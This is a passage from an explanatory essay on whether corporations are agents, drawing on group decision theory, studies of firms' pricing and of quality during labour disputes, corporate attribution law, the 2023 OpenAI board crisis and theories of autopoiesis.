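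Geometric averaging avoids this. For two people, it multiplies their probabilities for each possibility, takes the square root and rescales the results to add up to one. In the duel, it gives about 80 per cent in either order. Dietrich proves that, under a mild continuity condition, a group can maximise expected value and learn consistently only by averaging beliefs geometrically and values in the ordinary way. He requires the group to follow unanimous preferences only when its members share all their beliefs, because agreement on a single probability can be spurious. Two directors may each give a pump a 60 per cent chance of selling well, one because she expects a drought and thinks droughts help sales, the other because he expects rain and thinks rain helps sales. For the launch, the geometric average is also 0.5, so the board should still reject it.

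### One aim or a coalition?

Economists usually avoid these problems by assuming that a firm has a single aim, making as much profit as it can. List suggests that a profit-maximising firm may fit the textbook picture of a rational, self-interested agent better than any human being. If the two directors cared only about the company's profit, they would still disagree about the regulation but not about what each outcome was worth, so averaging their probabilities could not override a unanimous vote.

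In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March described a firm as a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders, suppliers and customers, whose demands differ. The firm's goals come from bargaining among these groups and usually take the form of acceptable levels, such as a minimum market share or profit. When results fall below one of these levels, people in the firm look for a remedy and stop when they find one that is good enough.

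The bargaining never produces a complete set of priorities. Cyert and March called the result the "quasi-resolution of conflict". Each department deals with its own part of a problem according to its own goal, and the firm tolerates the resulting inconsistencies. At the pump company, the sales department wants every model in stock, the factory wants long runs of a single model, and the finance department wants as little money as possible tied up in the warehouse, but no one ranks these goals.

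The company practises what Cyert and March called sequential attention to goals. After customers complain about late deliveries in the spring, it builds up its stock. When the bank worries about its cash in the autumn, it runs the stock down. The two policies conflict, but because the company deals with one complaint at a time, nobody has to decide which goal matters more.

If Cyert and March are right, a company may have no stable preference between full shelves and spare cash. It could still be an agent, since people also attend to one goal at a time, and an observer who knew about the complaints could still predict much of what the company would do. But the observer would need to know which department's problem was getting the most attention, and a single goal for the whole firm would explain less of its behavior.

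### Nearly uniform prices in American shops

A firm that wants profit should charge more where its customers are less sensitive to price, so its prices are a good test of whether it pursues profit. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2017), in *Uniform Pricing in US Retail Chains*, used weekly sales records for 1,365 products in 9,415 American food stores in 64 chains from 2006 to 2014. For each store they estimated the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales change when the price rises by 1 per cent. They took care to separate the effect of price on demand from the effect of demand on price.

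In their model, the most profitable price is the cost of one more unit multiplied by η/(1 + η), where η is the price elasticity of demand. That price is about 1.55 times cost at a store with an elasticity of −2.81, and about 1.82 times cost, or 17 per cent higher, at a store with less price-sensitive customers and an elasticity of −2.22. These elasticities are typical of stores near the two ends of the range within one chain. The actual price difference between such stores averaged 0.4 per cent.

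DellaVigna and Gentzkow estimate that the median food chain could earn $16.1 million more a year, or 1.6 per cent of its revenue, by adjusting prices to each store. If the chain's prices were completely uniform, it would lose $19.6 million a year compared with adjusting them to each store. These estimates depend on a simplified model of demand. The estimated losses were somewhat smaller when DellaVigna and Gentzkow measured customers' responses over a quarter instead of a week, and they could not directly measure any long-term damage to a chain's reputation from charging different prices.

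Assuming that chains want profit is still useful for some predictions. DellaVigna and Gentzkow calculated how closely prices follow the formula, where a score of 1 would mean that they follow it fully. The score was 0.83 when they compared whole chains, which is statistically indistinguishable from 1, but 0.09 when they compared stores within a chain. Someone who took Dennett's intentional stance and treated each chain as a profit-seeker could predict quite well how prices differ between an expensive chain and a cheap one, but would do badly at predicting how one chain's prices differ between a rich suburb and a poor town.

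Mergers provide further evidence that these pricing policies belong to the companies. DellaVigna and Gentzkow found 114 stores that passed from one chain to another. Each store's prices closely followed those of its old chain before the switch and those of its new chain soon afterwards. The stores' mix of customers did not change systematically, so local demand cannot explain the change in pricing.

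Managers and consultants offered two main explanations for uniform pricing. One was concern for the brand, since customers might resent paying more than people elsewhere. If so, the chains could still be maximising long-run profit. DellaVigna and Gentzkow doubt that brand concern is the main reason, because few shoppers know what a store in another city charges, and the same grocery chains vary the price of petrol between locations.

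They suspect that managerial inertia matters more. Pricing teams have limited skills and attention, and other departments may have to bear the costs of a change that brings them few benefits. A former executive at a large retailer explained that any new pricing method had to fit in with budgets for markdowns and with regional profit targets. He said a typical manager would respond, "Your science does not solve my job." Chains that stood to lose more did vary their prices more, which fits the idea that changing the system has a large fixed cost. In the executive's account, as in Cyert and March's, the targets a company uses to pursue profit can stop it from making more.

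### An airline with three departments

In the supermarket study, the evidence of how decisions were made comes mostly from prices. But for *Organizational Structure and Pricing* (Hortaçsu, Natan and colleagues, 2021), a large American airline provided its internal forecasts, the code that sets its fares, and two years of data on nearly 300,000 flights over 470 domestic routes.

Three departments at the airline contribute to each fare. One plans routes and capacity, a second draws up a list of possible fares, and a third, called revenue management, forecasts demand. A formula then combines their work to calculate how many seats to offer at each price. For each flight, the formula assumes that the airline has no other flights and no competitors, and it does not account for being run again the next day.

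The second department often puts fares on the menu that are too low by the third department's estimates. If the formula always offered the cheapest fare, in 98 per cent of cases the airline could have increased its revenue by raising the price, according to those estimates. The analysts in revenue management know this, so they deliberately inflate their demand forecasts, which makes the formula hold back cheap seats. On average, predicted bookings exceed actual bookings by 15 per cent, and the share of flights priced too low falls to 38 per cent.

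Hortaçsu and colleagues find no sign that the departments' incentives diverge. All of them are trying to increase the airline's profit. They also find that neither department could do much better by changing its own behaviour. Removing the fares that look too cheap would cut revenue by about 5 per cent, because the other department's forecasts are already distorted. The analysts could gain by exaggerating more, but raising the bias by over half would add less than 1 per cent.

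Hortaçsu and colleagues calculated that, on routes with no more than two flights a day, a single decision-maker with unbiased information would earn 14 per cent more than the airline does. That is a demanding standard, since even the smallest flights have far too many combinations of fares and seats for anyone to check them all. The airline's conduct still shows that a shared goal does not guarantee coherent attitudes. If we take the official forecast as the airline's belief about demand, the belief is false, and the analysts who wrote the forecast know it. The forecast makes sense only as a correction to a faulty formula. An observer would misjudge what the airline believes from the forecast alone, and might misjudge what it wants from the fares alone.

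### Mistaken firms and firms with other goals

A company that fails to maximise profit may have other goals, or it may be pursuing profit badly. The car dealers' choice of bonus contract helps distinguish the two, because it was a choice between two sums of money. In 2018 and 2019, the more expensive contract doubled both the joining fee and the bonuses. A dealer that would make money on the cheaper contract would therefore make twice as much on the more expensive one, and a dealer that would lose money should have signed neither. Only a dealer that wanted to limit its possible losses had a reason to choose the cheaper contract.

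Huffman and colleagues followed 4,170 dealerships from 2017 to 2019 and analysed the choices of those that joined the scheme at least once. Counting each dealer once a year, 20 per cent of the choices turned out less profitable than an alternative, at an average cost of $18,453 a year. Some of these dealers were unlucky, since they had to choose before they knew their sales, but many of the mistakes were predictable from past sales.

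Economists have long argued that competition will eliminate firms that make such mistakes. Competition did reduce the mistakes here, mostly because dealers chose better, since few went out of business during the three years. But even in the most competitive quarter of cases, 17 per cent of choices were mistaken, at an average cost of $18,231. If competition makes a dealer more attentive to its contract, its earlier mistake is more likely to have come from carelessness than from a preference for earning less.

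Firms can also pursue profit using poor predictions. *Rationalizing Firm Forecasts* (Bloom, Codreanu and Fletcher, 2025) found that firms' forecasts were biased, contained predictable errors and were too certain. In randomised trials, better use of data and stronger incentives modestly improved the forecasts, but the improvements did not last into later rounds. Training had no measurable effect.

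Some companies do correct themselves. *Firms Have Partial Knowledge* (2025), a summary from the Becker Friedman Institute in Chicago, describes the economist Avner Strulov-Shlain's study of supermarkets after a reform banned prices ending in 99. Shoppers focus too much on the first digit, so raising a price from 4.99 to 5.00 cut demand by 5 to 9 per cent. The best response to the ban was to use prices ending in 90. About 40 per cent of prices moved to that ending, but 20 per cent moved to 00, just over the threshold that the old prices had avoided.

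The mispricing cost firms about 0.75 percentage points of profit at first, but BFI reports that they recovered within a year. By then, only 5 to 8 per cent of prices ended in 00. A product whose price ending had changed from 00 to 90 was 15 times more likely to keep the new ending than to go back. One would expect this of firms that want profit and learn from their sales, and it would be hard to explain if their prices were only a habit.

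The American chains showed no comparable move away from uniform pricing over nine years. The supermarkets affected by the ban had recent experience with both kinds of price ending, but a chain that has never charged different prices in different stores has little evidence of what it is losing. People in the industry told DellaVigna and Gentzkow that managers were unaware of the possible gains because they had not experimented. A company that wants profit can still miss a lot of it if no one's job includes making the comparison that would reveal the loss.

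## How does a corporation act through people?

Suppose the pump company's board votes on the three premises and so decides to fit the safety guard to the press. The decision doesn't change anything in the factory until someone spends the money and uses the tools to carry it out. Staff, money and tools make up the company's implementation capacity, its means of acting in the world.

The directors' votes count as the company's decision because its bylaws and the general law let a majority decide at a properly called meeting. The board instructs the purchasing manager to buy the guard. When she signs an order for $60,000, her signature is the company's promise, and the company owes the money. A warehouse clerk accepts the delivery and an accountant pays the bill, both on the company's behalf. A fitter then stops the press and bolts the guard on, which counts as the company installing it.

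As List points out, a group agent cannot act unless some of its members act. The company's dependence on the fitter is constitutive, which means that his work installing the guard is the company's act of installing it. An insurer's warning might have caused the company to install the guard, but it would not have been part of the installation.

The fitter also phones his sister during the shift, but nobody would say the company phoned her. Attribution rules, the legal rules that determine whose acts and knowledge count as the corporation's, distinguish the bolting from the phone call.

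### Signatures and dropped spanners

Lawyers call a person who acts for someone else an "agent" and the one they act for the "principal". Philosophers use "agent" in a different sense, and the purchasing manager is an agent in both senses. Under the standard American statement of the law, which Kolt (2025) quotes in *Governing AI Agents*, the relationship arises when the principal agrees that the other person will act on its behalf and under its control, and that person agrees to do so.

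The purchasing manager had actual authority because the board gave her the instruction. If the board had privately limited her to orders of up to $50,000, the supplier could probably still hold the company to the contract, since the company had put her in a post whose holders normally place such orders. Lawyers call this apparent authority. A company can therefore make a binding promise that its own rules forbid, although it can discipline the employee afterwards.

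A different rule covers accidents, because nobody authorises them. If the fitter carelessly drops a spanner on a visiting customer, the company must pay for the injury even if it chose and trained him with great care. This is vicarious liability, under which an employer is liable for the wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. The court must find that the fitter was careless and was doing the company's work, but it need not find that the company was careless. The fitter is liable too, but the customer will usually sue the company because it has more money.

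American federal courts apply a similar principle to crimes if the employee meant to benefit the company. English courts have generally refused to apply it to crimes that require a guilty mind, so they had to decide whose mind could count as the company's.

### Whose mind is the company's?

Their answer was the identification doctrine, which treats a few people at the top as the company itself. In a 1915 shipping case, Viscount Haldane described such a person as the company's "directing mind and will".

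*Tesco Supermarkets Ltd v Nattrass* (1971) shows how narrow the doctrine is. A Tesco shop advertised packets of washing powder at 2s 11d, a shilling below the normal price. When the cheap packets ran out, an assistant filled the shelf with ordinary ones, and the shop manager didn't notice. A customer was charged the full price and complained. Tesco had a defence if the mistake was the fault of "another person" and the company itself had taken all reasonable care. The House of Lords acquitted Tesco. It held that the manager of one shop among hundreds was not part of the company's directing mind, so he counted as another person, and that the people who were part of it had set up a sound system of supervision.

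The sale to the customer was still Tesco's, though its directors knew nothing about it. The manager's conduct could therefore count as the company's in contract law, even though his carelessness did not count as the company's in criminal law.

Lord Hoffmann stated the general principle in *Meridian Global Funds Management Asia Ltd v Securities Commission* (1995), an appeal from New Zealand to the Privy Council in London. Two of Meridian's investment managers had used money under their control to buy 49 per cent of a listed company. New Zealand law required anyone who knowingly held 5 per cent or more to disclose the holding. Meridian did not, and argued that its board had not known about the purchase.

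Hoffmann distinguished the rules in a company's constitution, which make a board's vote the company's decision, from the general rules of agency and vicarious liability. If neither set of rules settles the question, a court has to work out whose act or knowledge the particular statute was meant to cover. The purpose of the disclosure law was to tell the market quickly who was buying, so the knowledge of the person with authority to buy counted as the company's. Otherwise a board could escape the law by monitoring its investment managers as little as possible.

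He added that there is no company "as such" behind the rules. This remark is about the company as a legal person, so it gives sceptics about group agency less support than it might seem to. Courts choose attribution rules to make statutes work, and a rule that suits a duty to disclose share purchases may be a poor guide to what a company believes.

### The senior-manager rule

Prosecutors complained that the directing-mind test rarely applied to anyone below the board. In a small firm, the owner who commits the fraud is also the directing mind, but in a large one, the person responsible may run a division of thousands and still not count as the directing mind. The law firm Slaughter and May, in *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), describes the reform that followed. From December 2023, a British company was guilty of fraud, bribery, money laundering and certain other economic crimes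 if a senior manager committed them within the actual or apparent scope of her authority.

Section 250 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* replaced that rule on 29 June 2026 with one that covers every criminal offence. It defines a senior manager as someone who plays a significant role in managing or organising all or a substantial part of the organisation's activities, or in deciding how to do so. The manager of a single Tesco shop would probably still fall outside the definition, but a regional manager might meet it. The older test remains as an alternative, according to a commentary on Mondaq, a website that publishes law firms' briefings.

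The pump company can be liable if its finance director lies to a bank, even though she has no authority to lie, because she has authority to tell banks about the company's accounts. According to the government's notes to the bill, quoted in Anthony Collins' *Liability for the acts of senior managers changes*, the act need only be of a type that the manager had authority to perform.

Slaughter and May points out that if a senior manager diverts the company's money into her own account, the company could be guilty of the fraud even though it was the victim, because the rule does not require any intention to benefit the company. Having excellent safeguards is not a defence either. By late May 2026, prosecutors had brought no cases under the 2023 version, so the courts had not yet decided how far down a hierarchy "senior" extends.

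Britain also has a group of offences that work differently from the senior-manager rule. Under the Bribery Act 2010, a company commits an offence if someone acting for it pays a bribe and the company cannot show that it had adequate procedures to prevent this. The court therefore examines how people organised the company, rather than examining one person's conduct and attributing it to the company.

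### The *Herald of Free Enterprise*

The difference matters when many people each do something slightly wrong. On 6 March 1987, the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge in Belgium with its bow doors open. Water poured onto the car deck, and the ship capsized within minutes, killing 193 people.

The crewman whose job was to close the doors was asleep in his cabin. The chief officer, who should have made sure they were shut, had gone to his post on the bridge. The captain could not see the doors from there, and the company's practice was to assume that the ship was ready unless someone reported a problem. A sister ship had sailed with its doors open in 1983. Captains had since asked for a warning light on the bridge, but managers ashore had dismissed the request. Mr Justice Sheen, who led the public inquiry, blamed a "disease of sloppiness" at every level of the company.

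Prosecutors charged the company and seven individuals with manslaughter. The trial judge accepted that a company could commit the crime, but only through a directing mind who was personally guilty of it. English courts would not combine several people's faults, although the American court in the Bank of New England case had combined what employees knew. The judge directed the jury to acquit the company and the five most senior defendants, and the prosecution dropped the case against the other two.

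List uses Pettit's ferry example to explain responsibility gaps. He adopts Johannes Himmelreich's definition, in which a gap arises when an entity that can act, but that we do not treat as responsible, does something for which nobody else is fully responsible. The definition also requires that a normal human being would have been responsible for doing the same thing.

On List's view, a member is responsible for a corporate act only to the extent that he enacted it, authorised it or designed the organisation behind it. Merely contributing to it is not enough, and someone who enacts it is responsible only if he does so knowingly, willingly and without coercion. The sleeping crewman was at fault for sleeping, but he did not knowingly send a ship to sea with its doors open. The ferry company's directors had authorised a busy timetable, but not sailing in that state. The blame for the organisation's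 design is heavier, because someone chose a reporting system in which silence meant that all was well. List claims that all the blame these people fairly bear may still add up to less than we would assign to one person who ran a ferry this way. He would make up the difference by holding the company itself responsible, with penalties on its assets or its licence to operate.

Bhargava and Velasquez (2019), in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, think the idea of a shortfall of responsibility is confused. In their view, certain people either were or were not responsible for a terrible event, and the event does not create a fixed amount of responsibility that we must assign to somebody. Pettit also worries that, if companies cannot be responsible, people will set them up to do harm without blame. Bhargava and Velasquez reply that anyone who founds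 a company for that purpose is responsible for founding it and for trying to deceive others about their part.

Their first point is right about disasters in general, but Himmelreich's definition depends on a comparison with one human being, not on a fixed quantity of blame. A weakness of this comparison is that a single person who ran the ferry would have known at once about the earlier incident, the captains' requests and the sleeping crewman, while the company's knowledge was spread across different people and files. The imaginary ferryman may therefore look guiltier than the company because he knew more.

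In this case, though, the important information had reached the right people. Captains had written to the managers responsible for such requests, and those managers turned them down. This supports blaming the managers as much as it supports blaming the company for how it handled warnings. Bhargava and Velasquez's reply to Pettit is less helpful here, because nobody founded the ferry company to harm passengers, and its bad practices developed over years under people who mostly meant no harm.

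Pettit also argues, on practical grounds, that punishing a company gives its shareholders a reason to put better checks on its managers. Bhargava and Velasquez admit that this argument involves no confusion. Following the legal scholar John Hasnas, they object on moral grounds because the punishment falls partly on people who did nothing wrong.

The 2026 rule might not have changed the verdict, since it still requires one senior manager to have personally committed the offence. Parliament dealt with cases like the ferry case in the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007. Under that Act, an organisation is guilty if the way its senior management ran or organised its activities was a substantial part of a gross failure of care that caused a death.

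### Paying for effort that nobody can see

Attribution rules apply once someone has acted. They don't make the fitter bolt the guard on properly, and the company may be unable to tell whether he has. Economists call this the principal-agent problem, which arises when someone delegates work to a person who has different interests and whose efforts are hard to observe. Kolt identifies a 1976 paper on the firm by Michael Jensen and William Meckling as the classic treatment.

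A simple contract shows how large a loss the problem causes. Suppose the fitter's output is *e* + *ε*, where *e* is his effort and *ε*, which averages zero, is the effect of luck, such as breakdowns and late parts. The company can measure his output but not his effort. His disutility from effort is *e*²/2, so each additional unit is more unpleasant than the last. The company pays him a fixed wage plus a share *b* of his output.

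If he works slightly harder, his expected pay rises at the rate *b* and his cost rises at the rate *e*. He therefore increases his effort until *e* = *b*, and the fixed wage does not affect how hard he works.

If the company could observe effort, it would want him to continue until another unit of effort cost him as much as it produced. That happens at *e* = 1, where output is worth 1 and effort costs 0.5, leaving a surplus of 0.5 for the two to divide. The company could pay him a flat wage on condition that he supplied that effort.

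Since it cannot, it might set *b* at 1 and let him keep everything he produces in return for a fee. He would then choose the right effort, but every breakdown would come out of his own pocket. Most people would give up some income to avoid such uncertainty. On the usual assumptions, the risk costs him *rvb*²/2, where *r* measures his dislike of risk and *v* is the variance of his luck. The surplus is therefore

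*b* − *b*²/2 − *rvb*²/2,

which is greatest when *b* = 1/(1 + *rv*). If *rv* is 1, the best share is one-half:

| Worker's share *b* | Effort | Cost of effort | Cost of risk | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.188 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.281 | 0.281 | 0.188 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Under the best available contract, the fitter works half as hard as he would if the company could see his effort, and the surplus is 0.25 instead of 0.5. Neither side has made a mistake. If he did not mind risk, *b* could be 1 and nothing would be lost.

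The problem gets worse when the company can measure only part of what it wants. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that if a worker can divide his effort between quantity and quality, and the company can measure only quantity, a strong bonus draws him away from quality. It may then be better to pay a plain salary. But a worker on a plain salary does nothing in this model, while most salaried employees do a good deal, so something besides the contract must explain their effort.

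### Orders that people will follow

In *The Functions of the Executive* (1938), Chester Barnard, who ran a telephone company in New Jersey, thought that the authority of an order lies with the person who receives it, because an order that nobody obeys has no authority. Employees obey many orders without considering them, a range Barnard called the "zone of indifference". They hesitate over other orders and refuse some. The more the benefits of the job outweigh its burdens, the wider the zone is. Colleagues help to maintain it because they usually disapprove of someone who questions every instruction.

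Herbert Simon developed the idea in *Administrative Behavior* (1947) and called it the zone of acceptance. On his account, an employee accepts authority when she lets another person's decision guide what she does without judging its merits herself. In a 1951 paper, he used this to explain why firms employ people instead of buying each task separately. The pump company does not know in January which machines will need repair in June, so it pays the fitter a wage, and in return he lets it choose his tasks later, within limits. He will fit the guard on Tuesday or Thursday, on this press or the next one, but he may refuse to disconnect an alarm or move to another city.

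A company needs its workers to do more than accept orders, because no list of instructions covers everything a good fitter does, such as noticing that a bolt feels wrong. Unions exploit this in a "work-to-rule", in which members follow their orders exactly and take no initiative, so the work slows down or gets worse.

### Tyres from Decatur

The damage done when workers stop taking care is difficult to measure, because the company usually cannot see it either. *Strikes, Scabs and Tread Separations* (Krueger and Mas, 2002) studied tyres from Bridgestone/Firestone's factory in Decatur, Illinois, a case in which lawsuits and congressional hearings had made the company's private records public.

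In early 1994 the company demanded twelve-hour shifts that alternated between day and night, and a 30 per cent pay cut for new employees. The union's contract expired in April, its members struck in July, and the company hired replacements. The union offered to return to work unconditionally in May 1995, but the company recalled strikers only gradually, and the two sides did not settle until December 1996. In August 2000, Firestone and Ford recalled 14.4 million tyres, mostly because the tread could separate from the steel belts at speed. American regulators linked the tyres under investigation to 271 deaths.

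Krueger and Mas compared tyres made in Decatur during the dispute with those made there in other years, and both with tyres of the same size from factories in Joliette, Quebec, and Wilson, North Carolina. Workers there still made tyres largely by hand. After allowing for the number and age of the tyres and some other differences, they found 339 per cent more damage or injury claims against Decatur tyres made during the dispute than otherwise expected. Complaints to the regulator showed a similar pattern. These tyres made up 9 per cent of production between 1991 and 1999 but about half of the failures.

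Firestone blamed the design of the Ford Explorer and the low tyre pressure that Ford recommended. But tyres made at Decatur during the dispute also did worse in Firestone's own laboratory tests, which held speed, load, pressure and temperature constant. Firestone conceded that a disproportionate number of the bad tyres came from Decatur, but Quality Magazine's *Firestone Revisited* reports that the company denied that the labour dispute played any role.

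The timing of the defects does not fit well with the obvious explanation, that untrained replacements caused them. Defects were unusually common in early 1994, when the company made its demands and the regular workforce was still building the tyres. They were also common in late 1995 and early 1996, when replacements and returning strikers worked side by side. NBER's *Labor Dispute Caused Poor Quality Products* (2003), a summary by the American research organisation that circulated the study, gives Krueger and Mas's estimate that the excess defects led to more than 40 deaths.

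The study does not prove that anyone deliberately built a bad tyre. Workers were on long shifts under heavy pressure, and one said he had pierced blisters in tyre walls with an awl under protest. The company had not yet introduced long shifts in early 1994, so they cannot explain the defects from that period, but resentment, fatigue and disorganisation are hard to separate afterwards. Krueger and Mas advise caution about applying the result elsewhere, since economists could study this factory only because its tyres had failed so badly.

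### Caterpillar's machines at auction

Caterpillar, the American construction machinery maker, provides a broader test. Its contract with the United Auto Workers expired in 1991, and the union accepted a new one only in 1998. The union struck twice, and its leaders called a work-to-rule campaign among members who were back at their jobs. Mas (2007), in *Labor Unrest and the Quality of Production*, reasoned that buyers of used machines would eventually discover faults that Caterpillar's inspectors had missed. He collected data on 48,043 auction sales from 1994 to 2002 and compared machines made in the United States with those made abroad, mostly in Europe and Japan, before, during and after the dispute.

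American machines from the dispute years sold for about 5 per cent less than expected from the comparison. Their owners also resold them more often, and independent appraisers rated their condition lower in reports that bidders could not see. Mas estimates that the inferior equipment caused a loss of at least $400 million.

He could not tell which factory had made each machine, so he treated all American machines of those years as affected. Most probably were, because unionised plants employed 15,100 of Caterpillar's American manufacturing workers and non-union plants only 2,250. The second strike, from June 1994 to December 1995, is a harder problem. Office staff, new recruits and temporary workers built many of the machines during it, so some of the decline may reflect their inexperience. Either way, the company could replace people and keep its production lines going, but the work was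 not as good.

A company can override its staff's wishes if it can afford the consequences, and for Caterpillar the dispute was probably still worth it. Mas calculates that the savings on wages most likely exceeded the cost of the poorer machines, and the company's earnings rose by 46 per cent in 1994 despite the strike.

### Five days at OpenAI

In November 2023, OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, was a business controlled by a non-profit, whose directors owed their duty to a mission of developing AI for the benefit of humanity. On Friday 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. They also removed the chairman, Greg Brockman, from the board, and he resigned from the company that day.

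Altman's dismissal was legally OpenAI's decision, because the directors had the power to dismiss him. Over the next three days, they appointed two interim chief executives in turn. By Monday, Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, had offered jobs to Altman and Brockman and indicated that their colleagues would be welcome too. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed it too, although he had voted for the dismissal as a director.

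Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board. Of the directors who had dismissed him, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat.

Barnard's theory fits these events closely. Employees who would have followed hundreds of ordinary instructions from the board refused to accept this decision, and their colleagues' signatures made it easier to refuse. But the size of the zone also depends on what people can get elsewhere. Firestone and Caterpillar could threaten to replace strikers, whereas OpenAI's staff could threaten to leave because Microsoft had offered them jobs. Many of them also stood to make money from a planned sale of employee shares, which the crisis had put in doubt. The letter is therefore poor evidence of what they thought about Altman's candour.

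The directors could have held firm and kept their legal authority over a company with almost no one left to carry out its decisions. According to the employees' letter, they had told the company's leaders that its destruction could be consistent with the mission. The law firm WilmerHale, which the new board hired to review the affair, concluded in March 2024 that the directors had acted within their discretion in dismissing Altman and had not expected the dismissal to destabilise the company.

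## Does a corporation keep itself in existence?

If OpenAI's employees had all left for Microsoft in November 2023, OpenAI would still have existed in law. It would have owned its software and owed its debts, and its directors could have kept passing resolutions. But it would have had no one to run the computers or answer customers. The legal entity and the working organisation need separate upkeep, and either can fail while the other continues.

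### Existing on paper

The legal entity is cheap to maintain. Each year, a Delaware corporation has to file a short report, with a $50 fee, and pay a franchise tax of at least $175 for being incorporated there. It also needs a registered agent, someone with an address in the state who accepts lawsuits and official letters for it. Some companies do this for thousands of corporations. A corporation that leaves its tax unpaid for a year loses its charter, but it can usually get the charter back by paying what it owes.

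A company with no staff, no customers and nothing to sell, which lawyers call a shell, can last for decades if somebody pays a few hundred dollars a year. A company can also outlive all its owners. The English company lawyer L. C. B. Gower told of a private company that survived after a bomb killed all its shareholders at a general meeting during the Second World War. In Delaware, if deaths leave a corporation with no directors, any shareholder, or the executor of a shareholder who has died, can call a meeting to elect new ones.

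The working organisation can also outlast the legal entity. Suppose the pump company goes bankrupt, and a rival buys the factory, the brand and the order book and rehires the staff. The same people then make the same pumps in the same factory for a different corporation.

A shell company does not maintain itself, because it does nothing and someone else has to pay for its upkeep. It is harder to say whether a working company renews itself or people renew it.

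### How a cell makes itself

The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela coined the word "autopoiesis", from the Greek for "self" and "making", to describe how a system can produce the parts that produce it. Their main example was the living cell. Chemical reactions inside a cell make the molecules of its membrane, which would otherwise decay, and the membrane keeps the chemicals close enough together to react. The cell still depends on its surroundings to supply food and take away waste, but it makes its own parts.

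Varela, Maturana and Uribe (1974), in *Autopoiesis*, simulated a minimal case on a computer. Particles of "substrate" wander around a grid that also contains a catalyst. When two meet near the catalyst, they fuse into a link, and links can join into a chain. Sometimes a chain closes around the catalyst, forming a wall. Substrate can pass through the wall, but the catalyst and loose links cannot, so new links collect inside. Links also decay at random. When a link in the wall decays, a loose link can drift into the gap and close it, so the wall lasts much longer than any of its links.

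A pump company seems different, since it turns castings into pumps and sells them, and the pumps do not become parts of the company. Maturana and Varela called a system allopoietic if it produces something other than itself. But the company also trains fitters, mends its machines, rewrites its manuals and earns the money to pay for all this. The British management theorist Stafford Beer was sure that such activities were enough to make a company autopoietic. Mingers (1995), in *Autopoietic Organizations and Social Systems*, quotes his claim that firms, universities and whole countries are autopoietic because they survive, even if their appearance and apparent purpose change.

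Survival alone is weak evidence that a corporation keeps itself in existence. A crystal also lasts a long time, but it does nothing to maintain itself once it has formed. *What kinds of groups are group agents?* (Lewis-Martin, 2022) uses the crystal to explain a further requirement, precariousness. A system is precarious if each of its processes would stop or run down without support from the others. A cell is precarious, and so is a business that has to meet a payroll every month.

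### Three conditions for an agent

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, built a general definition of agency on such ideas. It does not mention beliefs or desires. A system has to meet three conditions:

- **Individuality:** the system itself marks off what belongs to it from its surroundings.
- **Interactional asymmetry:** it is an active source of its dealings with those surroundings.
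- **Normativity:** it regulates those dealings by norms of its own, so it can succeed or fail by its own standards.

A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions because it makes its own membrane, drives its own movement, and needs the sugar to stay alive. Barandiaran and colleagues think life is sufficient but not necessary for agency. The processes that make up an agent could be social habits instead of chemical reactions, so the definition does not exclude companies from the start.

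### Where does the company end?

A desk, a lamp and a computer form a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them together. To avoid relying on an observer in this way, Barandiaran and colleagues look for a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other, makes at least one other possible, and would run down on its own. The pump company's main activities form a loop of this kind:

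| Activity | What it needs | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Money for wages | Training |
| Training | New recruits | Production |
| Production | Trained staff | Sales |
| Sales | Finished pumps | Wages and further hiring |

If a company's sales stop, it soon cannot pay wages, and its other activities stop too. Lewis-Martin calls activities that depend on each other in this way "operationally closed" and finds an example in universities. Lecturers cannot do their jobs without administrators and students, and administrators would have nothing to administer without teaching and research.

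The parts of this loop are activities, such as a fitter's work putting guards on the company's presses. If the factory closes, that work stops, but the fitter goes on living and may soon find another job. The argument would fail if it counted the fitter himself as a part, because he does not deteriorate when the company does.

The definition also has to separate the company from the things it needs. The sun is part of plants' environment because they depend on it but it does not depend on them. Lewis-Martin says that customers are likewise outside a business, even though it could not last without them. This works for a hospital that buys one pump from the company every ten years. It works less well for a foundry that sells nine-tenths of its castings to the pump company and is the company's only supplier. Each would run down without the other, so the test of mutual dependence seems to place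 the foundry's work in the same network, although in law they are two corporations with separate debts. The test may pick out a real system, but that system's boundary may not match the company's.

### Does the company drive its own dealings?

Any system and its surroundings affect each other, so the second condition needs some way of saying which of them is acting. Barandiaran and colleagues first consider energy. A bacterium spends its own energy when it swims, but a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work, and gliding is still something the bird does. They therefore ask whether the system can change the terms on which it and its surroundings affect each other. In slightly simplified notation, their model is:

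d*S*/d*t* = *F*(*S*, *E*; *Q*)

d*E*/d*t* = *G*(*S*, *E*; *Q*)

Δ*p* = *H*(*S*), where *p* is part of *Q*

*S* is the state of the system, *E* is the state of its environment, and *Q* is the set of conditions under which they interact. The first two equations are symmetrical because the system and the environment each change in response to both. The third is not, because at certain times the system's state changes some of the conditions, *p*. A diver who steps off a cliff changes the conditions by doing so, even though gravity controls nearly everything that follows.

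The pump company can do something similar. Let *E* be the price of copper and *S* the company's cash. Normally, a rise in the price reduces the cash. The company can change *p* by signing a contract to buy copper at a fixed price for a year. The market price still moves, but it no longer has the same effect on the company's cash.

People and machines supply the energy for this, but on this account that doesn't count against the claim that a corporation keeps itself in existence. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, points out that a whispered word carrying about a billionth of a joule can set millions of people moving. A signed order for copper also uses far less energy than the lorries and furnaces it sets going.

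A more serious objection is that one part of a corporation may do all the regulating. *Defining Agency* requires the changes to come from the system as a whole, not from a part that acts as a central controller, so a firm whose owner watches the copper market and decides everything herself would have trouble qualifying. The firm would have a better claim if a buyer reported the price, the finance department set a limit and the board approved the contract.

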